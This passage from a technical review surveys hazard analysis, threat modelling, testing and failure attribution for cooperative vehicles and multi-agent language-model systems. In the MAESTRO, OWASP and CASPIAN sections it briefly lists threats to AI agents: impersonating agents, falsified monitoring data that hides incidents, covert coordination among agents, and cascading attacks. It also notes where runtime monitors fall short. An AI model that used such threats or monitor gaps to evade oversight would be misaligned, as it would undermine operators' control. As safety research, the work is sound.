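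The team found 98 unsafe control actions. In one, the supervisory controller switches on cooperative cruise control without specifying which vehicle to follow. The team turned the unsafe actions into constraints that the design had to meet and rated these on the scales of ISO 26262. Nearly all were rated D, the highest level, because the electric car had no airbags, the controllers were in use in practically every scenario, and there was no backup if they failed. With so many constraints at the same level, the ratings can't have helped much in deciding what to fix first.

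The fourth step is to find out why each unsafe action might occur. For the missing reference vehicle, one possible cause was that radio and perception fail together, so the car misjudges where the others are and receives no message to correct it. The team also identified weaknesses that recurred as causes and recommended, for example, that the car be able to detect a loss of traction.

Oscarsson and colleagues, who count only these last two steps as STPA proper, found the search for causes the hardest and most repetitive part. They had lists of common causes to work from, but in practice they brainstormed until nobody could think of another. The completeness of the result therefore depends on who takes part, and they say critics have found the same weakness in other methods. They still judged STPA efficient and well suited to cooperative driving. They wrote the paper before the competition,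 so it cannot show whether the vehicles later met a fault that the analysis had missed.

### A hauler between two controllers

*A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, by Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, gives a less favourable verdict, based on a study of an automated quarry. At a research site of Volvo Construction Equipment, eight driverless haulers carried crushed rock between two crushers while people operated an excavator and a wheel loader. A server called Fleet Control gave each hauler its missions, but an operator could take over a single hauler by remote control, for instance to remove it for repairs. The study applied STPA to this change of control.

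An analysis of a simplified version of the case found 15 unsafe control actions. Some faults were harmless, such as a late request for control, which only frustrates the operator. Others were serious. For example, if Fleet Control releases a hauler that nobody has requested, the hauler switches to remote mode and may keep moving with no controller connected.

Baumgart and colleagues object that STPA looks at one control action at a time, which they say makes it impossible to find dangers that arise from several actions together, cascading failures or changes of state. The control diagram also leaves out which state each machine is in, so it cannot show that two machines are in inconsistent states. They conclude that STPA suits fixed, single systems. Their earlier paper, *Can STPA be used for a System-of-Systems?* (2018), also reported shortcomings in the method.

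To fix this, they add a simulation with Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram in which circles stand for states, bars for the transitions between them, and markers show which states are active. A transition takes markers from one circle and puts markers in another, and can include a delay. The researchers draw a net for each machine or server, join the nets into one, and run it with different delays.

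In one run, the hauler's net had markers in "autonomous" and "remote" at the same time. A real hauler cannot be in both, so the researchers treated this as a warning and looked for the cause. They found it could happen if the operator hands a hauler back to Fleet Control, perhaps by mistake, and immediately asks for it again. Fleet Control may by then have ordered the hauler into autonomous mode, and if the connection is slow, the old and new orders conflict, even though each message is reasonable by itself. Designers who know of the problem can add confirmations for critical messages or more safe states.

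The example is small, with one hauler and two hauler states. Baumgart and colleagues acknowledge that the nets become very complex as machines are added. They also had to adjust the joined net until the normal workflow ran, which can introduce errors. They found it hard to argue that the finished net was correct.

STPA can find at least some of these dangers, so the claim that it cannot is also too strong. Oscarsson's team used it to find a cause that combined two simultaneous failures. Leveson and Thomas's handbook lists a controller's inaccurate model of the machine's state as a standard cause to look for in the fourth step. The simulation adds a way to try many timings that people in a workshop could easily overlook. Diemert and Weber (2023) call STPA well suited to systems that change their own behaviour during operation, although they too propose an extension of it.

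The quarry researchers later relied more on guidewords. Baumgart and colleagues' guidance for practitioners describes a site at three levels: the whole site, the interactions between machines, and the single machine. For the whole site, the guideword "late" may mean a delay in noticing an unauthorised person, while between machines it may mean an old position report. The researchers added "incorrect" for a mission that arrives on time and in the right format but with the wrong content.

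In *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*, the same team compared two designs for taking remote control of a hauler. The operator's request went to Fleet Control in one and directly to the hauler in the other. The team drew the messages in order, used a short program to turn the drawings into a table, and had experts fill in how each machine and message could fail. In both designs, the hauler could leave the fleet before the remote control had connected, and in the worst case no emergency stop would reach it in between. The table also recorded where on the site a failure happens, because a hauler that starts moving by mistake is far more dangerous where people repair machines than at a charging station.

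### Threat models that go layer by layer

Security engineers have their own methods, such as Microsoft's STRIDE, which sorts threats into six kinds, including false identities and tampering. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that these methods do not properly cover agents that learn, behave unpredictably and interact. Huang's alternative is MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published. Its seven layers describe the software and services around language-model agents, so they do not match perception, communication, reasoning and control:

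| Layer | One of the threats listed |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Inputs that lead the model to wrong conclusions |
| 2. Data operations | Altered data in an agent's store |
| 3. Agent frameworks | A compromised software library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Overload that makes agents unavailable |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | False monitoring data that hide an incident |
| 6. Security and compliance | A security agent that fails to notice a threat |
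| 7. Agent ecosystem | A malicious agent that poses as a legitimate one |

An analyst first divides the system among these layers and goes through the list of threats for each, then looks for threats that cross layers. After rating every threat by likelihood and impact, the analyst plans protections and puts them in place along with continuous monitoring.

In Huang's example of a threat that crosses layers, an intruder in the infrastructure alters an agent's stored data, which then corrupts the model's next update. Huang names five kinds of such threats. In one, a goal that has gone wrong in one agent spreads to others, which resembles the cascades seen in experiments with language-model agents. In the framework, Huang tells analysts to look for these connections but gives no rules for tracing them, whereas each arrow in the error graph of Zhang, Luo and colleagues has a condition.

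OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, had already published a list of threats to AI agents. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies that list to systems with several agents, combines it with MAESTRO's layers, and includes case studies.

*Overview*, the opening part of a playbook based on the guide, explains some reasons groups of agents are hard to secure. When several agents contribute to a decision, it is very hard to tell which agent supplied each step and whether that step was legitimate. The playbook also counts deadlocks and inconsistent states as security weaknesses, because an attacker who can influence the timing of messages can cause them. Such conflicts can also happen by accident, as they did when the quarry's operator caused one.

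A list of threats covers only what its makers thought of. A few months after the guide appeared, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, identified several gaps in it. One was the breakdown of reasoning between an agent that plans and an agent that carries out the plan, which can happen without an attacker. Others were unsafe delegation and covert coordination that emerges among agents.

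The layers have also changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June, has ten layers in three domains, with governance, safety, monitoring and identity management applying across the others. The layers seem to be a convenient way to organise a search for hazards and threats, and two careful analysts could reasonably divide the same system differently.

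There is little evidence on how well the search works, and Huang reports no tests. Huang and Habler (2025), in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, applied the method to a protocol that agents use to communicate. This shows that people can use the method on a real design, but not how many threats they missed. Adoption may be the more immediate problem. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, praise the framework as a conceptual map but complain that companies already run agents in production without corresponding threat models.

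### Six failure modes and four stages

Language-model agents can also fail as a group when nobody attacks them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, concentrate on such failures. They assume that a single organisation controls all the agents, and they describe six failure modes:

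| Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent makes an unexpected mistake and the others build on it |
| Communication failures between agents | Agents misread, lose or ignore information |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an error until they all agree on it |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what others know or will do |
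| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents that each pursue their own target produce a bad result together |

In one of the report's invented cases, an agent that manages a power grid describes a substation as "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand then causes a worse blackout. Checking each agent separately might not reveal the problem, because each uses the word correctly for its own field.

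Reid and colleagues recommend looking for these failures in four stages: simulations with simplified tasks, tests in an isolated but realistic environment, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full use with monitoring. The possible harm grows at each stage, so the aim is to catch problems while they are still easy to reverse. Results that contradict an earlier stage are a reason to stop and investigate. Even a successful pilot can be misleading, because the extra oversight may hide coordination problems that appear once that oversight is reduced.

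They also want analysts to ask at every stage whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For instance, a group with conformity bias would score very well on coordination if analysts took the easy approach of counting messages in which agents express agreement.

To allow for the gap between simulation and reality, they suggest multiplying the failure rate *p* seen in simulation by a safety factor *n*:

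$$p_{\text{deployment}} \approx n \times p_{\text{simulation}}$$

With a simulated failure rate of 1% and a factor of 5, an organisation would plan for a rate of 5%. The factor should be larger when the simulation is a less reliable guide, but there is no formula for choosing it. Multiplying also leaves the estimate at zero for any failure that never occurred in the simulation. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues therefore recommend disturbing the system, for example with contradictory goals or a malfunctioning agent, instead of repeating normal runs.

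### What goes in, what comes out and what is proven

The methods differ in what analysts need before they can begin, and in what they have at the end:

| Method | Input | Result | Links between layers and agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 hazard analysis | A vehicle function and driving situations | Integrity levels and safety goals | Outside this step, which rates effects at the vehicle | 5GAA's valet parking is a worked example without a check against real faults |
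| 5GAA's trust tables | Data flows between the parties | Whose contribution must be reliable | Shows the parties involved but not how errors spread | Worked examples |
| STPA | Losses, hazards and a control diagram | Unsafe commands, their causes and design constraints | Follows commands and feedback, one command at a time | Flaws found in a cooperative driving module's design |
| STPA with Petri nets | The states of each machine | Conflicting states | Simulates the machines together | One conflict found in a simplified model |
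| MAESTRO and the OWASP guide | The software architecture, divided into layers | Ranked threats and protections | A separate search for threats that cross layers | Applications to existing designs |
| Gradient Institute's report | The agents, their tools and their setting | Measurements for six failure modes | Observes the agents as they interact | Invented cases, supported by research on single failure modes |

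These results are not directly interchangeable. ISO 26262 rates how severe a failure would be but not how often the malfunction occurs. Reid and colleagues measure how likely failures are and leave the organisation that uses the agents to assess severity. STPA alone provides neither severity nor likelihood, so Oscarsson and colleagues used the ratings from ISO 26262.

The best evidence that any of these methods finds real faults comes from STPA and the quarry team's later analysis. The KTH team changed its architecture because of what it found, and the quarry team found a serious flaw before it caused an accident: a hauler could lose contact with every emergency stop. Neither study had a comparison group, though, so another method, or a few days of careful thought by the same experts, might have revealed the same flaws. The number of entries doesn't measure success either, because a list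 of 98 unsafe actions may contain many variations of one problem and omit the action that later hurts someone. A fairer test would have separate teams analyse the same system with different methods and then compare their lists with the failures that occur in use.

Any such list also goes out of date. Baumgart and colleagues warn that a change in the weather, the routes or the number of machines at the quarry may mean that engineers have to revisit their safety arguments. With language-model agents, a new model version or even a reworded instruction can make the list outdated, because it can change how the whole group behaves. Reid and colleagues advise retesting after every software update to an agent.

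## Testing the whole system and finding which layer failed

A hazard analysis predicts possible failures, but developers have to run the system to learn what actually goes wrong. After a failure, they also have to find the part that needs repair. A component's own test score is a poor guide to how the system will fail or which part to fix.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, showed how loose the connection is by disturbing one module at a time. A module is a working part of a vehicle's stack, such as its detector or planner. They took 100 simulated drives that had gone well, added random noise to one module's output and repeated the drives. The table gives the share that then failed, averaged over three rounds, with the noise limit in brackets:

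| Noise added to | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected boxes | 3% (10%) | 4% (20%) | 19% (50%) |
| Predicted paths | 1% (0.1 m) | 17% (0.5 m) | 45% (1 m) |
| Planned path | 3% (0.1 m) | 15% (0.2 m) | 31% (0.5 m) |

Noise of up to half a metre caused nearly twice as many failures in the planned path as in the predicted paths. Random noise is a milder test than the steady half-metre shifts that made a car brake on a clear road in Zhang, Zhang and Mao's tests. An accuracy score that only counts errors does not show these differences.

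### What a whole-system test has to include

A test has to let time pass while the agents compute, whereas *SafeCoop* pauses its simulator. It also has to let agents join and leave during a run, since an agent that joins halfway lacks the earlier messages and one that leaves may have promised to give way. The quarry team's conflicting orders, for example, appeared only when a hauler changed controllers over a slow connection.

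The simulated cars' equipment also has to vary. If every car runs the same detector, the test cannot reveal a mismatch between software versions, and it may overestimate how often cars miss the same object.

Tests also need to combine faults. Guo and colleagues' route tests applied late messages and wrong poses in separate runs, but a real car can easily have both at once. Five agents with four layers each have 20 places where a fault can occur, which gives 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before testers vary the size or timing of the faults. Testers can't try every combination, so they need a way to search for the dangerous ones.

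### A search aimed at one module

Search tools for driving scenes usually look for any collision. Wang and colleagues ran two of them, AVFuzzer and BehAVExplor, for six hours per starting scene. Of the 363 collisions they recorded, 237 could not be traced to a single module, typically because several had made errors. Their own tool, MoDitector, looks for collisions in which one chosen module errs and the others work correctly.

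This requires judging each module by what it received. Suppose perception places a car one metre too far ahead. A good predictor will then place the car's whole future path one metre too far ahead, and a comparison with the true path would blame the predictor unfairly. MoDitector therefore shifts the true path by perception's current error before making the comparison:

$$\bar p_{t+k} = p_{t+k} + \Delta p_t$$

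Here *p* is the true position *k* steps after time *t*, and Δ*p* is perception's error at time *t*. The other modules get similar treatment:

| Module | What MoDitector measures | Error if above |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | One minus the average overlap of detected and true boxes, weighted towards near objects | 0.5 |
| Prediction | Largest distance from the shifted true path, weighted towards near objects | 0.1 |
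| Planning | Number of overlaps between planned positions and the predicted positions of detected objects | 0 |
| Control | Difference between planned and actual position and speed one step later | 0.05 |

By this standard, a planner has made no error if it hits a pedestrian that perception missed. A scene qualifies if it ends in a collision and only the chosen module exceeded its limit in the last half second.

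The measures are imperfect. The perception weight multiplies the overlap, so a perfectly placed box can count as an error if the only object in view is more than halfway to the edge of the sensor's range. The prediction measure assumes that perception's offset stays constant. If perception wrongly shows a nearby car drifting sideways at 0.6 metres a second, a predictor that continues the drift will be about 0.3 metres off after half a second, and the measure will count this as a prediction error even though it began in perception.

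To choose scenes, MoDitector gives each one a score:

$$\phi = \sum_{\text{last }0.5\text{ s}}\big(\delta_{\text{chosen}} - \bar\delta_{\text{others}}\big) - d_{\min}$$

The score rises with the chosen module's error δ and falls with the average error of the other modules and with the smallest distance *d* to another object. The program picks a scene, favouring high scores, and changes it. If the scene is promising, the program slightly adjusts the weather and the other vehicles' speeds. If it is weak, the program draws new routes and weather. If the new scene scores higher than the old one, the program keeps it for further changes.

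Wang and colleagues tested the driving software Pylot in CARLA, in four situations such as merging onto a motorway and turning left at a junction without signals. Each search lasted three hours. The table gives the number of qualifying collisions, summed over the situations and averaged over three repeats:

| Module at fault | Random scenes | Better of the two older tools | MoDitector |
|---|---|---|---|
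| Perception | 7.7 | 18.3 | 55.3 |
| Prediction | 23.3 | 25.3 | 75.3 |
| Planning | 34.0 | 34.3 | 71.7 |
| Control | 4.6 | 7.0 | 14.3 |

MoDitector found 216.7 such collisions in total, BehAVExplor found 79.0 and random scenes produced about 70, so searching for collisions in general was hardly better than chance at this task. The comparison for each module is more reliable than the total. MoDitector targets one module per search, whereas an undirected tool can find all four kinds of collision in one search, so the totals may compare four searches with one.

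The low number for control does not show that control is safe. Wang and colleagues point out that driving scenes of this kind cannot directly produce a sudden change in the vehicle's load, which is a standard way to test a controller.

They also checked the diagnoses by rerunning each collision with the blamed module's output corrected. This prevented 89% of the collisions blamed on perception and 89% of those blamed on prediction, which is good evidence that those errors mattered. It prevented all of the collisions blamed on planning and control, but the "correct" output in those cases was an emergency stop, which would probably also prevent many collisions caused by perception. The 100% result is therefore weak evidence that planning and control were at fault.

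For cooperating agents, MoDitector's main limitation is that it tests one vehicle that exchanges no messages and discards every collision in which several modules erred, including those where errors cascaded from one module to another. Wang and colleagues plan to extend the search to combinations of modules.

### Naming the agent and the step

MAST classifies the mistakes recorded in the logs of language-model teams, while failure attribution is meant to identify the agent and the step that caused a particular failure.

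Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. Let *Z* be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* with a correct action, and let the later steps follow correctly from it. If the changed run succeeds, the mistake was decisive. The answer is the earliest decisive mistake:

$$(i^*,t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)} t \quad \text{such that} \quad Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{ and } \ Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

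The Who&When benchmark has 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Of the runs, 126 come from automatically assembled teams and have about nine steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team that browses the web and reads files, and average 52 steps. Three experts labelled the runs by reading the logs, which took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run.

GPT-4o named the agent at fault most accurately when it was shown the whole log at once (53.5% correct). It named the step at fault most accurately when it went through the log step by step, but was correct only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would have been correct about 19% of the time for steps in the short logs and 4% in the long ones.

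*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the decisive error from harmless ones. A language model lists every apparent error and draws a graph of which steps depended on which. It links two steps only if the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. After picking an initial candidate for the decisive error, the method follows the links in both directions and estimates how much closer to the right answer the agents would have come if each step had been correct.

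In one example, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a small computer program. The web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and a third agent invented an answer from them at step 12. DCFA attributed the failure to step 12 because correcting that step helped most.

Averaged over six models, DCFA found 44.8% of the decisive steps in the short logs and 20.7% in the long ones, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the best older method tested. The second stage, which tries out corrections, raised the average over the two sets from 30.1% to 32.7% but increased the time per log from 32 seconds to about 300. It also needs the right answer to the original question, which developers have when they test a system on known problems but not when it fails in use. A model only simulates the corrections, without rerunning the agents.

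Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, published newer results in November. Their method starts from the final answer and works backwards through handovers between agents and through numbers or phrases that recur. It then shows a model only the connected steps in detail, with a brief overview of the rest. They also reran ten older methods, including DCFA and CORRECT, which compares a log with known error patterns. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, the shares of steps found were:

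| Method | Short logs | Long logs | All 184 | Tokens per log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 12.7% | 3.4% | 9.8% | 8,200 |
| DCFA | 43.7% | 20.7% | 36.4% | 141,200 |
| CORRECT | 53.2% | 25.9% | 44.6% | 20,600 |
| CoLFA | 54.8% | 29.3% | 46.7% | 7,100 |

CoLFA leads CORRECT by four runs out of 184, which could be luck, but it clearly uses fewer tokens. With a different model, DCFA did best on the long logs, finding 18 of 58 steps, while CoLFA found 16. On LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps, CoLFA found the exact step in 23.6% of cases and came within five steps in 36%.

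Attribution has therefore improved a great deal since 2025 but is still wrong more often than right. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of GLM-5.3-Flash left CoLFA at 46.2%, so changing the model does not always help. The labels may account for part of the remaining gap.

### Watching for cascades during operation

A diagnosis after the failure comes too late to stop it. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, monitor the agents while they work. Their program watches four channels: messages, shared memory, tool calls and their results, and signs of how each agent is running, such as response time and errors. For each pair of agents and each channel *c*, it estimates an influence:

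$$a_{ij}^{(c)}(t) = I\big(u_i\,;\,v_j \mid h_j\big)$$

This is the information that agent *i*'s activity *u* gives about agent *j*'s current behaviour *v*, beyond what *j*'s own history *h* already predicts. The program combines the channels into one table of who influences whom and calculates the table's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the two strongest patterns of influence in the group. A warning starts when overall influence grows and λ₂ catches up with λ₁, which Venkatesh and colleagues interpret as separate streams of influence locking together.

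Further tests are supposed to separate a real cascade from a burst of normal activity, but as published, two of them are almost always passed. The test for an abrupt shift requires the relative change in λ₂/λ₁ to exceed the absolute change, which is practically always true for a ratio below 1. For example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is an absolute change of 0.1 and a relative change of 0.2. Another test requires a route between agents whose weakest link is at least as strong as a weighted average of all links. Because a single link counts as a route, the strongest link always meets this condition. Removing the route test did change the measured results, so the program presumably differs from the published formulas.

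The evaluation used 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, each run in four frameworks. With the threshold set so that 5% of harmless runs raised an alarm, CASPIAN detected 79.0% of the attacks. Live warnings follow a separate rule, so the 5% false-alarm rate does not apply to them. They came within five turns of the attack in 74.3% of cases. Monitoring added 84 to 287 milliseconds per turn, less than 1% of the running time. In AutoGen, CASPIAN detected 86.8% of attacks, while a language model that read the whole log afterwards detected 71.3%.

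A false-alarm rate of 5% is high if cascades are rare. If one run in 1,000 contains a cascade, there will be about 63 false alarms for every correct alarm.

In 73 to 86% of detected cases, CASPIAN also identified the agent where the attack entered. But all the cascades in these tests were deliberate attacks. The method measures influence rather than truth, so a useful correction that spreads quickly could look much like a spreading error. Agents that make the same mistake independently would show no unusual influence, so this kind of monitoring is poorly suited to common-cause failures.

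### Checks from planning to operation

*Safety and Risk Pathways in Cooperative Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Nezami, Bano and colleagues, 2025) describes checks for a system whose agents write programs that allocate capacity in a mobile phone network. Before anything runs, the system checks whether the coordinator's chosen plan fits the planner's proposals and whether the code breaks any rules. It then runs the code in isolation and measures network speed and delay. Afterwards, it looks for conflicts between agents and for drift in their outputs from one run to the next.

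This order makes sense, because a bad plan is easiest to fix before another agent has turned it into code. The experiment gives only weak evidence that this order improves safety. Nezami and colleagues gave the agents 32 combinations of roles, such as a "minimalist" programmer, and ran each combination on five questions, five times. The average quality score, which they call a penalty although higher is better, rose from about 10 in the first run to between 46 and 48 in later ones. The five runs were not independent, because the agents remembered their earlier attempts. The model, GPT-3.5-turbo, was also already old.

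The measures also conflict. Minimalist programmers followed the allocation plan most consistently, yet some of their outputs varied the most between runs.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

A failure can have several causes, and correcting any one of them might have prevented it. The pedestrian would have been safe if the second car's camera had been clean or if the ego vehicle had slowed for the blocked view. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in a log can meet the definition of a decisive error, and that the benchmark takes the earliest by convention. The earliest cause is not necessarily the best one to repair.

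The opposite problem arises when two faults are each enough to cause the failure. Correcting only one does not prevent the failure, so a test like MoDitector's, which repairs one module and leaves the rest alone, would identify neither fault as a cause.

Human labels are themselves uncertain. In Who&When, the experts were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. For a later benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that before discussion, annotators' agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their labels were unanimous after discussion, but consensus can hide real ambiguity. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the differing views, because annotators can reasonably disagree about what the right strategy would have been.

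Rerunning the agents with one step corrected is a better check, provided developers compare the results with uncorrected reruns. Language-model agents vary from run to run, so a failed task may succeed the second time by luck. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) tried three repair methods on 536 failed runs and found that feedback on the failure gave no advantage over running the task again the same number of times. A success after a correction therefore means little until developers know how often the agents succeed without the correction.

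Planting a known error avoids disagreement over labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) placed its errors at random steps, whereas the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove from its test logs data that revealed where the errors were. A natural failure may also result from several small slips rather than a single error, as in the missing-character example.

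Simulators have a similar limitation, because they produce only the conditions somebody built in. MoDitector varied the weather and the other vehicles' movements, so it could not have found a failure that occurs only with a loose sensor mount or a crowded radio channel, however long it ran.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a system completes *n* independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time is

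$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So zero failures in *n* runs bounds the rate at about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The ten runs without a collision in Bansal and colleagues' test of a safety layer are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. (The approximation gives 30%, and is closer for larger *n*.) MoDitector needed about 176 seconds per scene, nearly all of it for the simulation. At that speed, one simulator would need:

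| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 17 years |

Using more computers shortens the testing time but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the number of runs needed rises from 30,000 to 47,000.

The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Thirty repeats of each of ten tasks make 300 runs, but if success depends mostly on the task, they provide little more information than ten runs would. Strictly speaking, the count must restart after any change to the software or the mix of agents, because the old runs tested a different system. A directed search cannot replace these runs because it selects dangerous scenes, so MoDitector's 217 collisions show that such scenes exist but not how often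 a car would meet one.
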